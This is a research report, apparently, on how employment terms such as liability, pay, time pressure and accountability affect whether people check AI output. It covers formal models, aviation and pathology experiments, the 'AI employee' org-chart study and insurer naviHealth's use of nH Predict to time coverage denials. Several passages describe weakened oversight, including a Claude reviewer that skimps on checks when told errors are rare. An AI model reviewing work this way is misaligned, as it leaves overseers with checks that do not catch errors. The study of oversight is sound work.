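# How Employment Terms Affect Human Oversight of Work Delegated to AI

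## A model of when a worker checks AI output

Checking AI output takes effort every time but helps only when the AI got something wrong. A worker who delegates a task to an AI system but remains responsible for the result must decide how much to check, and pay, liability and time pressure all affect that decision. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a small mathematical model of this decision. In the model, one worker has one task and can do it by hand, give it to the AI and accept the output unchecked, or give it to the AI and check the output. The model assumes that the worker knows how often the AI fails and chooses the option that benefits them most.

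### What the worker weighs

The worker sets two numbers between 0 and 1. The delegation probability $d$ is the chance of giving the task to the AI. The verification effort $s$ is the effort that goes into testing the output before accepting it. The worker picks both to maximise

$$U = b\,p - \ell\,(1-p) - \text{cost}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the final result is right, $b$ is what the worker gains from a right result and $\ell$ is what the worker loses from a wrong one. Turning a wrong result into a right one is therefore worth $b+\ell$, the worker's stake.

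A right result can come about in three ways, and the formula for $p$ adds them up:

$$p = (1-d)\,p_w + d\,p_a + d\,(1-p_a)\,\varphi(s)\,p_w$$

The task can be done correctly in three ways. The worker can do it by hand, which succeeds with probability $p_w$. The AI can do it, which succeeds with probability $p_a$. If the AI gets it wrong, the worker can notice the error and redo the task from scratch, again succeeding with probability $p_w$. The probability of noticing an AI error at effort $s$ is $\varphi(s)$, which is zero at zero effort and rises by less with each additional unit of effort.

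Doing the task by hand costs the worker $C_w$ in time and trouble, checking costs $C_v(s)$, and running the AI costs so little that the paper's illustrations set it to zero. A worker who finds an error pays $C_w$ too, since the task still needs doing. Collecting everything that depends on $s$ gives the net gain from checking:

$$(1-p_a)\big((b+\ell)\,p_w - C_w\big)\,\varphi(s) - C_v(s)$$

The AI errs with probability $1-p_a$. Catching an error is worth the stake times the probability that the redo succeeds, minus the labour of redoing the task. The effort of checking is subtracted whether or not the AI erred. The worker raises checking effort $s$ until the gain from a little more checking only just offsets the extra effort. If even the first bit of effort outweighs its gain, the worker does not check.

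Huang and colleagues write about benefits, losses and costs in general, so applying their formulas to employment contracts is this report's interpretation. Under this interpretation, liability for errors and the fear of losing a job over one both raise $\ell$. A bonus for correct work raises $b$. Time pressure raises $C_v$, because checking one item leaves less time for the next. If the client pays for wrong items as well as right ones, a piece rate, meaning pay per item completed, adds nothing to $b$ but still raises $C_v$, because time spent checking could have been spent completing more paid items.

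The model represents autonomy as the choices open to the worker. An employer who orders everyone to use the tool fixes $d$ at 1. A worker who can spot an error but cannot reject the output gains nothing by spotting it, and so has no reason to check. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes a related case from the economist Susan Athey's research on hiring, in which letting the AI overrule a manager leaves the manager unmotivated.

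### A worked example

The paper's illustrative values are $b=8$, $\ell=6$, $p_a=0.65$ and $p_w=0.75$, so the worker is somewhat better at the task than the AI. Let the task cost 2.5 to do by hand, let checking cost $C_v=s$, and let $\varphi(s)=1-1/(1+2s)$.

Catching an error is then worth $14\times0.75-2.5=8$ to the worker. The AI errs 35% of the time, so the net gain from checking with effort $s$ is $2.8\,\varphi(s)-s$. This gain is largest where its slope, $5.6/(1+2s)^2-1$, is zero, which happens when $1+2s=\sqrt{5.6}\approx2.37$, or $s\approx0.68$. (The paper's closed-form expression gives 0.67 because it drops a factor of 2 that the stated $\varphi$ includes.) At that effort the worker catches $1-1/2.37\approx58\%$ of the AI's errors, and the final result is right with probability $0.65+0.35\times0.58\times0.75\approx0.80$, which is higher than either the worker or the AI achieves alone.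 The worker also prefers checking, which gives a utility of 4.0, compared with 3.1 for unchecked delegation and 2.0 for doing the work by hand.

If checking costs twice as much, the same calculation gives $1+2s=\sqrt{2.8}$, and the worker catches 40% of errors. If instead the stake falls from 14 to 4 (a modest bonus and no liability, $b=4$ and $\ell=0$), catching an error is worth only $4\times0.75-2.5=0.5$. The first unit of effort yields $0.35\times0.5\times2=0.35$ and costs 1, so the worker checks nothing. Success drops to the AI's 65%, ten points below what the worker would achieve by hand. The worker checks only if the stake exceeds about 5.2.

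| Terms | Effort $s$ | AI errors caught | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.68 | 58% | 80% |
| Checking costs twice as much | 0.34 | 40% | 76% |
| Stake falls from 14 to 4 | 0 | 0% | 65% |
| Original stake, AI right 80% of the time | 0.39 | 44% | 87% |
| Original stake, AI right 90% of the time | 0.13 | 21% | 92% |
| Original stake, AI right 95% of the time | 0 | 0% | 95% |

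### Better AI, less checking

In the bottom half of the table, the job stays the same and only the AI improves. With the original stake, the first unit of effort yields $16(1-p_a)$ and costs 1, so the worker stops checking once the AI's error rate falls to one in sixteen ($p_a\approx0.94$). For the worker to start checking again, the stake would have to exceed about 16.7 at $p_a=0.95$ and 70 at $p_a=0.99$.

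Final success still rises, and an unchecked AI that is right 95% of the time is good enough for many tasks. But an employer who relies on the worker to check the output no longer has that check. If the worker had kept catching 58% of errors, success at that accuracy would be about 97%, with a little over half as many failures. Whether the difference matters depends on how much a failure harms the patient, client or claimant, and the worker takes that harm into account only to the extent that the contract gives them a reason to.

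*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proved that the problem is general. If pay depends only on whether the submitted answers are right, and rises linearly with the number of right ones, then keeping effort above any fixed level requires paying at least a constant divided by the AI's error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles this minimum. More elaborate pay formulas may slow this growth but cannot stop it. The theorem also covers random spot checks, because a spot check on an ordinary item nearly always finds a right answer whether or not the worker looked at it.

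Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School had earlier named this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational employer may respond by holding back better AI, by relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or by preferring a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The employer replaces the AI output with a wrong one on a small random share of items and pays a bonus for each planted error the worker corrects. Effort then depends on the share and the bonus, not on the AI's accuracy. In their simplest case, effort equals the share times the bonus, so planting errors in 5% of items with a bonus of 10 yields an effort of 0.5 whether the AI is right 90% or 99.9% of the time. This works only if workers cannot tell a planted error from ordinary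 output without checking. Yin and colleagues tried the scheme on survey and protein data with workers assumed to behave as the theory predicts, so it has not yet been tested with real annotators looking for a shortcut.

Some evidence suggests that people put in less effort when the AI is better. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave algorithmic recommendations to a random subset of the recruiters. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI, which was 75% accurate, stayed more alert and more critical.

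### What the institution wants

The institution has its own version of the utility function, with its own benefit and loss and only a fraction of the worker's effort cost. The paper sets the benefit at 14, the loss at 12 and the fraction at 0.3. The institution's stake, the benefit plus the loss, is therefore 26, compared with 14 for the worker. In the original example, the institution would want the maximum effort, $s=1$, which catches 67% of errors. The worker stops at $s=0.68$, which leaves a tolerable gap.

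When the worker's stake is 4, moving from manual work to unchecked delegation raises the worker's utility from 0.5 to 2.6 and lowers the institution's from 6.75 to 4.9. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation, and it involves no bias or misunderstanding. In their illustration, the institution requires a utility of at least 6.4, so the worker meets the standard when working manually but not when delegating without checking. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reaches a similar result with a simpler model, in which a person decides only whether to accept AI advice. Someone who is more accurate than the AI may still accept its advice when the gain from overriding it doesn't justify the effort. Higher stakes reduce the problem, but it disappears only if overriding takes no effort.

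The switch into over-delegation can be sudden. For a given level of checking, the worker's utility is a straight line in $d$, so it is best to delegate everything if the line slopes up and nothing if it slopes down. One example is a worker who is fast, so that doing the task by hand lowers utility by only 1, but who is poor at checking. Huang and colleagues measure checking skill by a number $\alpha$, with $\varphi(s)=1-1/(1+2\alpha s)$; $\alpha$ was 1 in the worked example and is 0.1 here. When the AI is right 67% of the time, this worker does everything by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. When the AI improves to 68%, the worker delegates everything, checks nothing, and succeeds 68% of the time, a drop of seven points.

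Improving the worker's checking skill can have a similar, milder effect. With the AI back at 65%, if this worker's $\alpha$ rises past about 0.35, the worker moves from manual work to checked delegation, with $s\approx0.75$, and success falls from 75% to 74%.

In the worked example, verification effort falls gradually to zero, while delegation changes abruptly. Effort can also jump if a cursory check finds almost nothing, because then only a thorough check is worth starting. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found this kind of behaviour when one Claude model reviewed drafts by another. Almost every review checked either nothing or everything, and the switch came near the break-even point implied by the costs stated in the prompt, though the average over many reviews looked smooth. The reviewer was a language model following a prompt, and people may well change their behaviour less sharply. Huang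 and colleagues show that adding a small penalty for heavy reliance on AI softens the jump in delegation but doesn't remove the cases in which the worker gains and the institution loses.

### Why a bigger reward can backfire

The obvious remedy is to give the worker a larger stake. Huang and colleagues model this as a transfer in which the institution gives the worker part of its benefit from each success. The results depend on who receives the transfer.

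In the worked example, a transfer of 1 raises the share of errors caught from 58% to 60% and the success rate from 80.2% to 80.6%. The institution's utility falls from 8.5 to 7.8 because it pays the transfer on every success, although the worker was already doing most of the checking. Another worker, whose cost of doing the task by hand is 1.45 and whose checking skill is 0.1, delegates without checking when there is no transfer. With the transfer, this worker is better off doing the task by hand, so the success rate rises from 65% to 75% and the institution gains about 1.4 after paying the transfer. A uniform bonus across a workforce produces a mix of these two results. Huang and colleagues find that such a transfer helps for only a narrow range of workers.

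Paying workers to check works better, if the institution can observe the checking. The worker with a stake of 4, who otherwise checks nothing, starts checking when the reward exceeds 0.65 per unit of verification effort, and a reward of about 0.94 restores the original 58%. That costs the institution roughly 0.64 per task and raises its utility from 4.9 to about 7.8. In the paper's own simulations, such rewards shrink the region in which AI lowers quality, though the size of the effect again varies by worker. Checking is hard to observe, however, because time on screen and clicks are easy to record but a worker can produce both without reading anything.

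An employer may also decide that careful work has become too expensive. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a firm that cannot observe effort and cannot pay less than zero when output is bad. To get careful work, the firm must pay enough for good output. The minimum is the extra effort that care takes, valued in money, divided by the chance that careless work fails. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI reduces the effort needed for passable work more than the effort needed for careful work. The extra effort of being careful then rises, so the required pay rises too, and some firms switch to low-paid jobs that require only passable output. Huang and colleagues take the worker's stake as given, but in this model employers may lower it when AI arrives.

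### Time limits and mistaken beliefs

A model can represent time pressure as a larger penalty for time spent checking. Huang and colleagues add another way, a fixed budget for the total time spent on manual work and checking. With a budget of 0.6, the worker from the main example can't do the task by hand, which takes 2.5, and can check only up to $s=0.6$. That still catches 55% of errors. With a budget of 0.2, the worker catches 29% of errors and succeeds 72.5% of the time, which is below the manual rate. Raising the stake doesn't increase checking here, because the worker already wants to check more than the budget allows. They find the worst results among poor checkers who would sensibly have worked by hand. The budget rules out manual work, so these workers delegate without checking.

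In a further extension of the model, workers can misjudge the AI's accuracy. They act on the accuracy they believe it has, while results depend on its true accuracy. In the worked example, a worker who believes the accuracy is 0.70 when it is 0.65 behaves much the same and still catches 54% of errors. A worker who believes it is 0.95 stops checking, and success falls from 80% to 65%. Workers who underestimate the AI do more of the work manually, which avoids some harmful delegation but also forgoes some useful delegation. *Counting the Bandages* directly tests overtrust, again with AI reviewers. Reviewers told that 3% of drafts were defective, when 30% were, made about seven fewer lookups per draft. This reduced effort accounted for all the extra misses, since reviewers fixed a wrong figure whenever they looked up a line that exposed it.

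### How well the assumptions hold

The formula for $p$ assumes that a worker who catches an AI error redoes the work uninfluenced by what the AI wrote. In practice, the draft usually influences the edit. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied novices revising AI-written audio descriptions of films. One participant working on *Tangled* added an action the draft had missed but went on calling Rapunzel "the woman", as the draft did. If this kind of anchoring cut the success rate of a redo from 75% to 50% in the worked example, the worker would also have less reason to check. The share of errors caught would fall to 44% and final success to 73%, slightly worse than with no AI.

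The model also leaves out false alarms, in which a checker replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues fitted the model to one clinician from a set of chest X-ray readings, they excluded the 4.9% of cases in which the clinician appeared to override a correct AI answer. In the remaining 38 cases, the clinician working alone was fully right 44.7% of the time, the AI alone 36.8%, and the clinician with AI 39.5%. The fitted model implies that the clinician put nearly the maximum effort into checking and caught 9% of the AI's errors, and that reading the X-rays without AI would have been the better choice. They present the exercise as a way to estimate the model's parameters from data, not as a test of the model.

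The model also considers only a single task, which probably makes it overestimate human oversight, meaning a person's checking of AI output with the power to correct, reject or stop it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that reviewers can judge only a limited number of outputs, however motivated they are, and that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. In the model, $\varphi$ depends on effort and skill but not on how rare errors are. If rarity halved the share of errors that each unit of effort catches, the worker in the worked example would stop checking when the AI reached 87.5% accuracy, rather than 94%.

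The model also treats the worker's skill as fixed. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, study an organisation that decides how much practice to give its human checkers when an automated checker works alongside them. In their simulation, detection reaches 99.3% while the best automated checker is working, compared with 86.8% for the weakest. But the organisation with the best checker stops giving its staff practice, and when the checker first fails, they catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% in the organisation with the weakest checker. Gan and Gan also cite an observational study of colonoscopy, in which doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Changes in the patient mix could explain part of that drop. If skill does decay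 this way, the one-task model understates the long-run harm from delegation, because leaving output unchecked also lowers $\alpha$ in later tasks.

The evidence on rational choice is mixed, even before counting the measured effects of pay and accountability. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, as they would if they were weighing effort against benefit. But they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who corrected AI-extracted entries in emissions tables showed only a weak tendency to under-report errors to save work. Those who disliked AI made more corrections and were more accurate overall, although they sometimes changed entries that were right. The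 AI's accuracy on the first three screens had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven, whereas the worker in the model would have checked harder after three bad screens.

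## Experiments on accountability, pay and workload

In the model, a worker checks AI output when enough is at stake and checking takes little enough time and effort. Experiments can test this by changing one condition, such as who has to answer for a mistake, while keeping the task and the machine the same. The oldest experiments come from aviation psychology, where researchers studied how people monitor automated cockpits decades before people used language models to draft reports.

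### Monitoring alongside other work

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that people monitor a machine less when it usually works. In four 30-minute sessions, participants kept a simulated aircraft on target with a joystick and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants had to notice and correct the faults the system missed. Those whose system was equally reliable throughout caught about a third of these faults, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught about 82%.

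In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, without also steering or managing fuel. They caught nearly all the faults the automation missed, whether or not its reliability varied. Automation with constant reliability led to poor monitoring only when participants had other tasks to do at the same time.

An employer can weaken a reviewer's check by adding other duties, without changing the review itself. A claims handler who reviews AI decisions between phone calls has the same duty on paper as one who only reviews, but is in the position of the participants who were also flying the aircraft.

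Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found this reduced monitoring, called automation complacency, in both experts and novices, and practice did not remove it. They also examined automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice, or miss what it fails to flag, because they don't look for other evidence. It affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it. They attribute both problems to where people direct their attention. If people's attention drifts away from a reliable machine without any decision to stop checking, a bonus or a threat may not bring it back.

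Skitka measured such errors in more detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights, with 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

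The aid still improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An employer who looked only at the average would see a success and miss the students' failures in the cases where a human check was the only protection.

Overtrust does not explain these errors well. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it guessed that it announced 81%. In the model, a worwho underrates the machine checks more than necessary, yet these students overlooked about 40% of the events the aid missed. They found the task as difficult as the other students did and reported trying just as hard, so they probably did not think they were doing less than they should.

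Rosbach and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test with a current type of AI system in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice and with and without time pressure. The advice improved overall performance, but the specialists gave up correct estimates for wrong AI ones at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though with 28 participants the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase. It did seem to make them more serious, because specialists in a hurry relied more on the wrong advice. The experiment also varied time pressure rather than the number of tasks, so it does not repeat the 1993 comparison.

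Workplace evidence points to the same limit on attention, though without a controlled comparison of workloads. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that aimed to double productivity with AI. The goal became achievable, partly through changes in how staff reviewed work, and human attention and judgement became the new bottleneck.

### Having to justify the result

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether holding people responsible reduces inattention, which it could not do if inattention were entirely involuntary. They used a simulated flight task of the same kind, told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which aspect of it they would have to justify. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unannounced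 events and followed less wrong advice. Having to answer for response speed or the steering task did not bring the same improvement.

Accountability helped when it covered the thing that needed checking. A reviewer whose manager asks only about turnaround time is also accountable, with consequences for missing the target, but careful checking makes that target harder to meet.

A later experiment found a benefit from accountability with a much less reliable aid. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but not if the experimenters had made them accountable, so accountability seems to have protected them from the aid's extra mistakes.

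The result with professionals was different. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested 25 airline pilots used to highly automated cockpits, on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or gave false information. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. However, some pilots said afterwards that they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation. These pilots were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors.

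The experiment had only 25 pilots, which may explain part of the difference. A sample that small can reliably detect only a large effect, so the result does not rule out a benefit like the one seen in students. The pilots were also already accountable for their flying. An airline pilot answers to an employer and a licensing authority, and would normally be on board the aircraft. An interview with a researcher adds little to those reasons to be careful, but it may be the only reason for a student earning course credit.

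The finding about felt accountability is also only a correlation. The researchers found it by looking back through the data, and did not assign anyone to feel accountable. Careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable, or pilots may feel more accountable because they have just checked everything. The study therefore doesn't establish that an employer who strengthened this feeling would get more checking.

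The pilots' accounts give a reason to distrust what people report about their own checking. When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there. An employer who asks reviewers whether they looked at the evidence may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

Some forms of accountability do not encourage careful thought. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on judgement in general and concluded that accountability produces more careful and self-critical thinking mainly when people learn of it before they make up their minds and do not know which answer their audience prefers. The audience also has to be well informed, interested in accuracy and in how people reached their decision, and entitled to ask. When people know which answer the audience prefers,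 they tend to move towards it. A reviewer who is accountable to a manager, and knows that the manager wants the AI's output approved, can most easily satisfy the manager by approving it.

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, gave people a real work task online and told them whether an AI or humans would evaluate their work. People with an AI evaluator produced more, but their work was worse than that of people with human evaluators who produced the same amount. The quality was lower whether humans or a language model graded the work. People with an AI evaluator also used outside tools more, including language models, though this didn't appear to explain the lower quality. The participants were producing work rather than checking an AI's, so the result applies only indirectly to human oversight. Still, it is a warning for employers who plan to have one AI system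 assess how well people review another's output.

### When the AI is called an employee

An employer can also change who feels responsible for work while leaving actual responsibility where it was. Some companies now give AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, a name and a place on the organisation chart. Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues from the consultancy BCG surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance about this. According to Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, 31% said their organisation presents AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said it lists AI agents on its organisation or work charts. One manager described an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people at that company ask why Kevin made the mistake.

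Wiles and colleagues then invited the managers to an experiment in which each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. Managers in the same field got the same documents, but each manager read one of three descriptions of who had drafted them: an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. The final sample had 813 managers.

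On average, describing the AI as an employee made no significant difference to any main outcome. It had an effect only among managers whose employers already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which describes a July 2026 version of the paper, reports that error detection in this group was about 16% lower when the AI was described as an employee rather than a tool.

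An earlier draft of *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), dated March 2026 and marked preliminary, gives the scores behind that figure. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors that a manager caught with the share of flagged items that really were errors. In the subgroup, the score fell from 0.44 to about 0.37, a drop of 16%, but this is not a count of missed errors. Across the whole sample, managers who believed that an AI tool had written the documents caught only about 41% of the errors.

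The share of managers in the subgroup who asked for further review also rose, from 50% with the AI tool to about 72% with the AI employee. With the AI employee, they assigned themselves about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents and the AI system about 8 points more. Wiles told HCAMag that these managers were passing the problem on because they no longer saw it as their job.

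Managers in the experiment earned money for requesting another review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost money for requesting one if they had caught more. Most caught fewer than half, so requesting a review was usually the right choice. In the subgroup, managers who believed an AI employee had written the documents made the right choice about 17 percentage points more often than those with the AI tool. A more favourable interpretation of the results is that these managers checked less well but were better at recognising when someone else needed to look. Whether this leaves an organisation worse off depends on whether it has a second reviewer who checks any better.

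The cost of requesting another review had a much larger effect than the label. With the AI tool, 98% of managers requested one when it was free, but about 45% did so when a request could cost them money. Employers who want reviewers to raise doubts may get more from removing the penalty than from relabeling the AI.

The subgroup result is best treated as a lead to follow up. If 23% of the 713 managers who submitted reviewed documents had AI agents on their charts, the subgroup had only about 55 people for each of the three descriptions. The label's effect on error detection differed between the subgroup and other managers by about twice the standard error. If the label affected both groups equally, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in thirty. The evidence on requests for review is stronger, at nearly three times the standard error, while the evidence on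 shifted responsibility falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

The managers were also not randomly assigned to the subgroup. Their organisations were larger, and they were less likely to be executives. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or managers' use of AI could explain the pattern, but none of these produced the same results. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists field, review frequency and AI use as the characteristics balanced across the three descriptions, but not whether AI agents appear on the chart. The full analysis plan is not public, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers chose this comparison before seeing the data.

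The descriptions also differed in more than the label. In the finance version, managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might check a new tool more carefully than an assistant that had apparently done acceptable work for half a year. Managers were also told that they had used the tool to draft the documents, whereas ALEX-3 had drafted them alone. Either difference could have reduced checking.

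Some public summaries leave out the main limitation, which is that the effect was confined to a subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that people found 18% fewer errors, without this qualification. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, summarising their article in the Harvard Business Review, likewise present the drop in review quality as a general result. They also report that treating AI as an employee did not meaningfully increase people's intention to use it, which removes one of the main arguments for the practice.

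If the subgroup result holds up, it would add to the study of pilots, in which researchers tried to increase accountability and saw no clear effect. In this experiment, a change in wording seems to have made managers feel less responsible, although they still had to sign off the documents. Wiles recommends naming a human owner to answer for each AI agent's errors, but the experiment did not test that arrangement.

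### Paying for independent judgement

Employers can influence checking more directly through pay. The usual pay scheme for AI-assisted decisions rewards correct answers, however the person reached them. In the model from *When Thinking Pays Off*, people paid this way accept AI advice too readily.

Suppose a correct answer pays 6 pence, working out an answer takes effort worth 1 penny, and the person is right 70% of the time. Working alone is worth $0.7\times6-1=3.2$ pence on average. Accepting the AI's answer is worth 6 pence times the AI's chance of being right, so the person does better by accepting whenever that chance is above 53%. If it is between 53% and 70%, the person is better off accepting the AI's answer even though the AI is less accurate than they are.

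The paper's remedy is a bonus for correct answers that people work out themselves. The bonus should equal the cost of the effort divided by the person's chance of being right, which here is $1/0.7\approx1.4$ pence. Working alone is then worth 4.2 pence, and accepting the AI's answer is better only if the AI is right more than 70% of the time. Harder tasks need larger bonuses because they take more effort and people succeed at them less often.

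The experiment compared the usual pay with two bonus schemes, with 60 online participants in each group. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and a rating of its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves. The researchers picked ten photographs on which people and the AI did about equally well, ten on which the AI did better and ten on which people did better. The maximum payout was £1.80 under all three schemes.

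| Scheme | Pay per correct answer | Bonus for solving it oneself | AI answers accepted | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pay | 6p | None | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p on every image | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p when AI confidence was low | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but much of the reduction was on images where the AI did better than people and accepting its answer made sense. On those images, acceptance fell from 73% to 30% with the fixed bonus and to 52% with the targeted one. On images where people did better, and accepting was most likely to be overreliance (accepting a wrong AI answer), acceptance fell from 22% to 15% with the fixed bonus and to 13% with the targeted one. People on the usual pay were already solving most of these images themselves.

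The fixed bonus was too generous because it paid people to redo work even when the AI was never wrong. In the example above, with 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 for solving it oneself, working alone is still worth 3.2 pence, while accepting the answer of an AI that is never wrong is worth only 3.

A bonus for solving images oneself can also reward people who only pretend to do so. Participants saw the AI's answer before they chose to solve an image themselves, so they could enter the same answer and collect the bonus. They chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time with the fixed bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with the usual pay. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, since people on the usual pay had no bonus to collect, and people who solve more images will agree with the AI more often. But several participants admitted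 that they had solved images just for the money. An employer who paid people to show that they work independently of the AI would have the same difficulty telling independent work from copying.

The targeted bonus was meant to direct effort to where people could help most. It worked best on images where people did better than the AI, raising accuracy from 50% to 57%. Across all images, accuracy rose by one percentage point. The gain was 1.3 points on images that carried a bonus and 1.0 points on the others. The paper argues that the bonus worked through its targeting because only the first of these gains was significant, but the two are nearly the same.

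The paper's statistical tests make these accuracy gains look more certain than they are. A difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups of 60 people would normally give a test statistic of around 0.5, far too small to rule out chance. The paper reports values of 5 and 6, apparently because of how it weights participants. By an ordinary test, even the seven-point gain on the images where people did better might not be significant. The fall in acceptance is large enough to pass any reasonable test. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that pay changes how often people accept AI answers, but much weaker evidence that it improves their decisions.

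The extra thinking also slowed participants with the targeted bonus, who completed fewer images and reported a higher mental workload. Multiplying average accuracy by images completed gives about 15 correct answers each in five minutes, compared with 16 for the usual pay and 17 for the fixed bonus. An employer who counts correct answers per hour would therefore consider the targeted bonus worse than either alternative. One who cares more about the harm done by each wrong answer might accept the slower pace, but would have to give workers more time.

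Another weakness of the targeted bonus is that it relies on the AI's confidence, so it gives people no extra reason to check an answer that the AI gets wrong with high confidence. The paper says that the scheme needs well-calibrated confidence, meaning that answers rated 90% likely to be right are right about 90% of the time. Even then, about one in ten of those answers would be wrong, and the reviewer would earn nothing extra for finding the errors. The planted errors proposed by Yin and colleagues avoid this problem because any item could contain one.

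## Insurance reviewers told to match an algorithm

Employers can pay staff to think independently of an AI, but they can also penalise them for departing from its answer. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, described such penalties at naviHealth, a company that manages care for American health insurers. They drew on internal documents and interviews with current and former staff, most of them anonymous. UnitedHealth Group, which owns naviHealth, disputes their main findings.

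### From prediction to denial

NaviHealth works for insurers that sell Medicare Advantage plans. These are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and some disabled people. After leaving hospital, many patients need rehabilitation in a nursing facility. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days of this care after a three-day hospital stay. A private insurer saves money when the patient goes home sooner.

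NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay, what therapy they will need and what help they will need afterwards. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnoses and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to use a spoon or get to the toilet. To make these estimates, the software compares these details and the patient's age and living situation with a database of six million earlier patients.

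The estimate is based on what happened to similar patients, which may differ from what this patient needs. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician, told Ross and Herman that patients' conditions often change suddenly during care, and that a cut-off based on an average would hurt the neediest. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out that how long past patients stayed also depended on whether they could afford to remain and had family to help them at home. NaviHealth had published no study of how accurate the predictions were.

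A training document told coordinators to mention the tentative discharge date on their first visit and again one or two days before a denial. They also had to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted date. As the date approached, the coordinator collected the medical records and either pressed for more days or recommended a denial to a physician the company calls a medical director. If the medical director ended coverage, the patient could leave, pay for further care or appeal.

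When nursing facilities objected that a patient could not safely leave, the training document told coordinators to answer that the prediction already accounted for the severity of the patient's condition, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the question was meant to draw out evidence that would justify a longer stay.

One of the patients was Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. She still could not dress herself or use the bathroom alone. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate in concluding that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. More than a year later, a judge called the insurer's decision speculative at best and ruled that she was owed payment for more than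 three weeks of care.

UnitedHealth describes a smaller role for the tool. In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed with sworn statements from two managers, UnitedHealth Group told a court that nH Predict helps coordinators plan discharges and choose review dates. It said coordinators set those dates using their own clinical judgement, and can approve further days but cannot deny them. It also said that only medical directors can deny coverage, and that they do so without relying on the tool. Walter's records conflict with that last claim, although her insurer was not UnitedHealth and her case predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth in May 2020.

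### The 1% target

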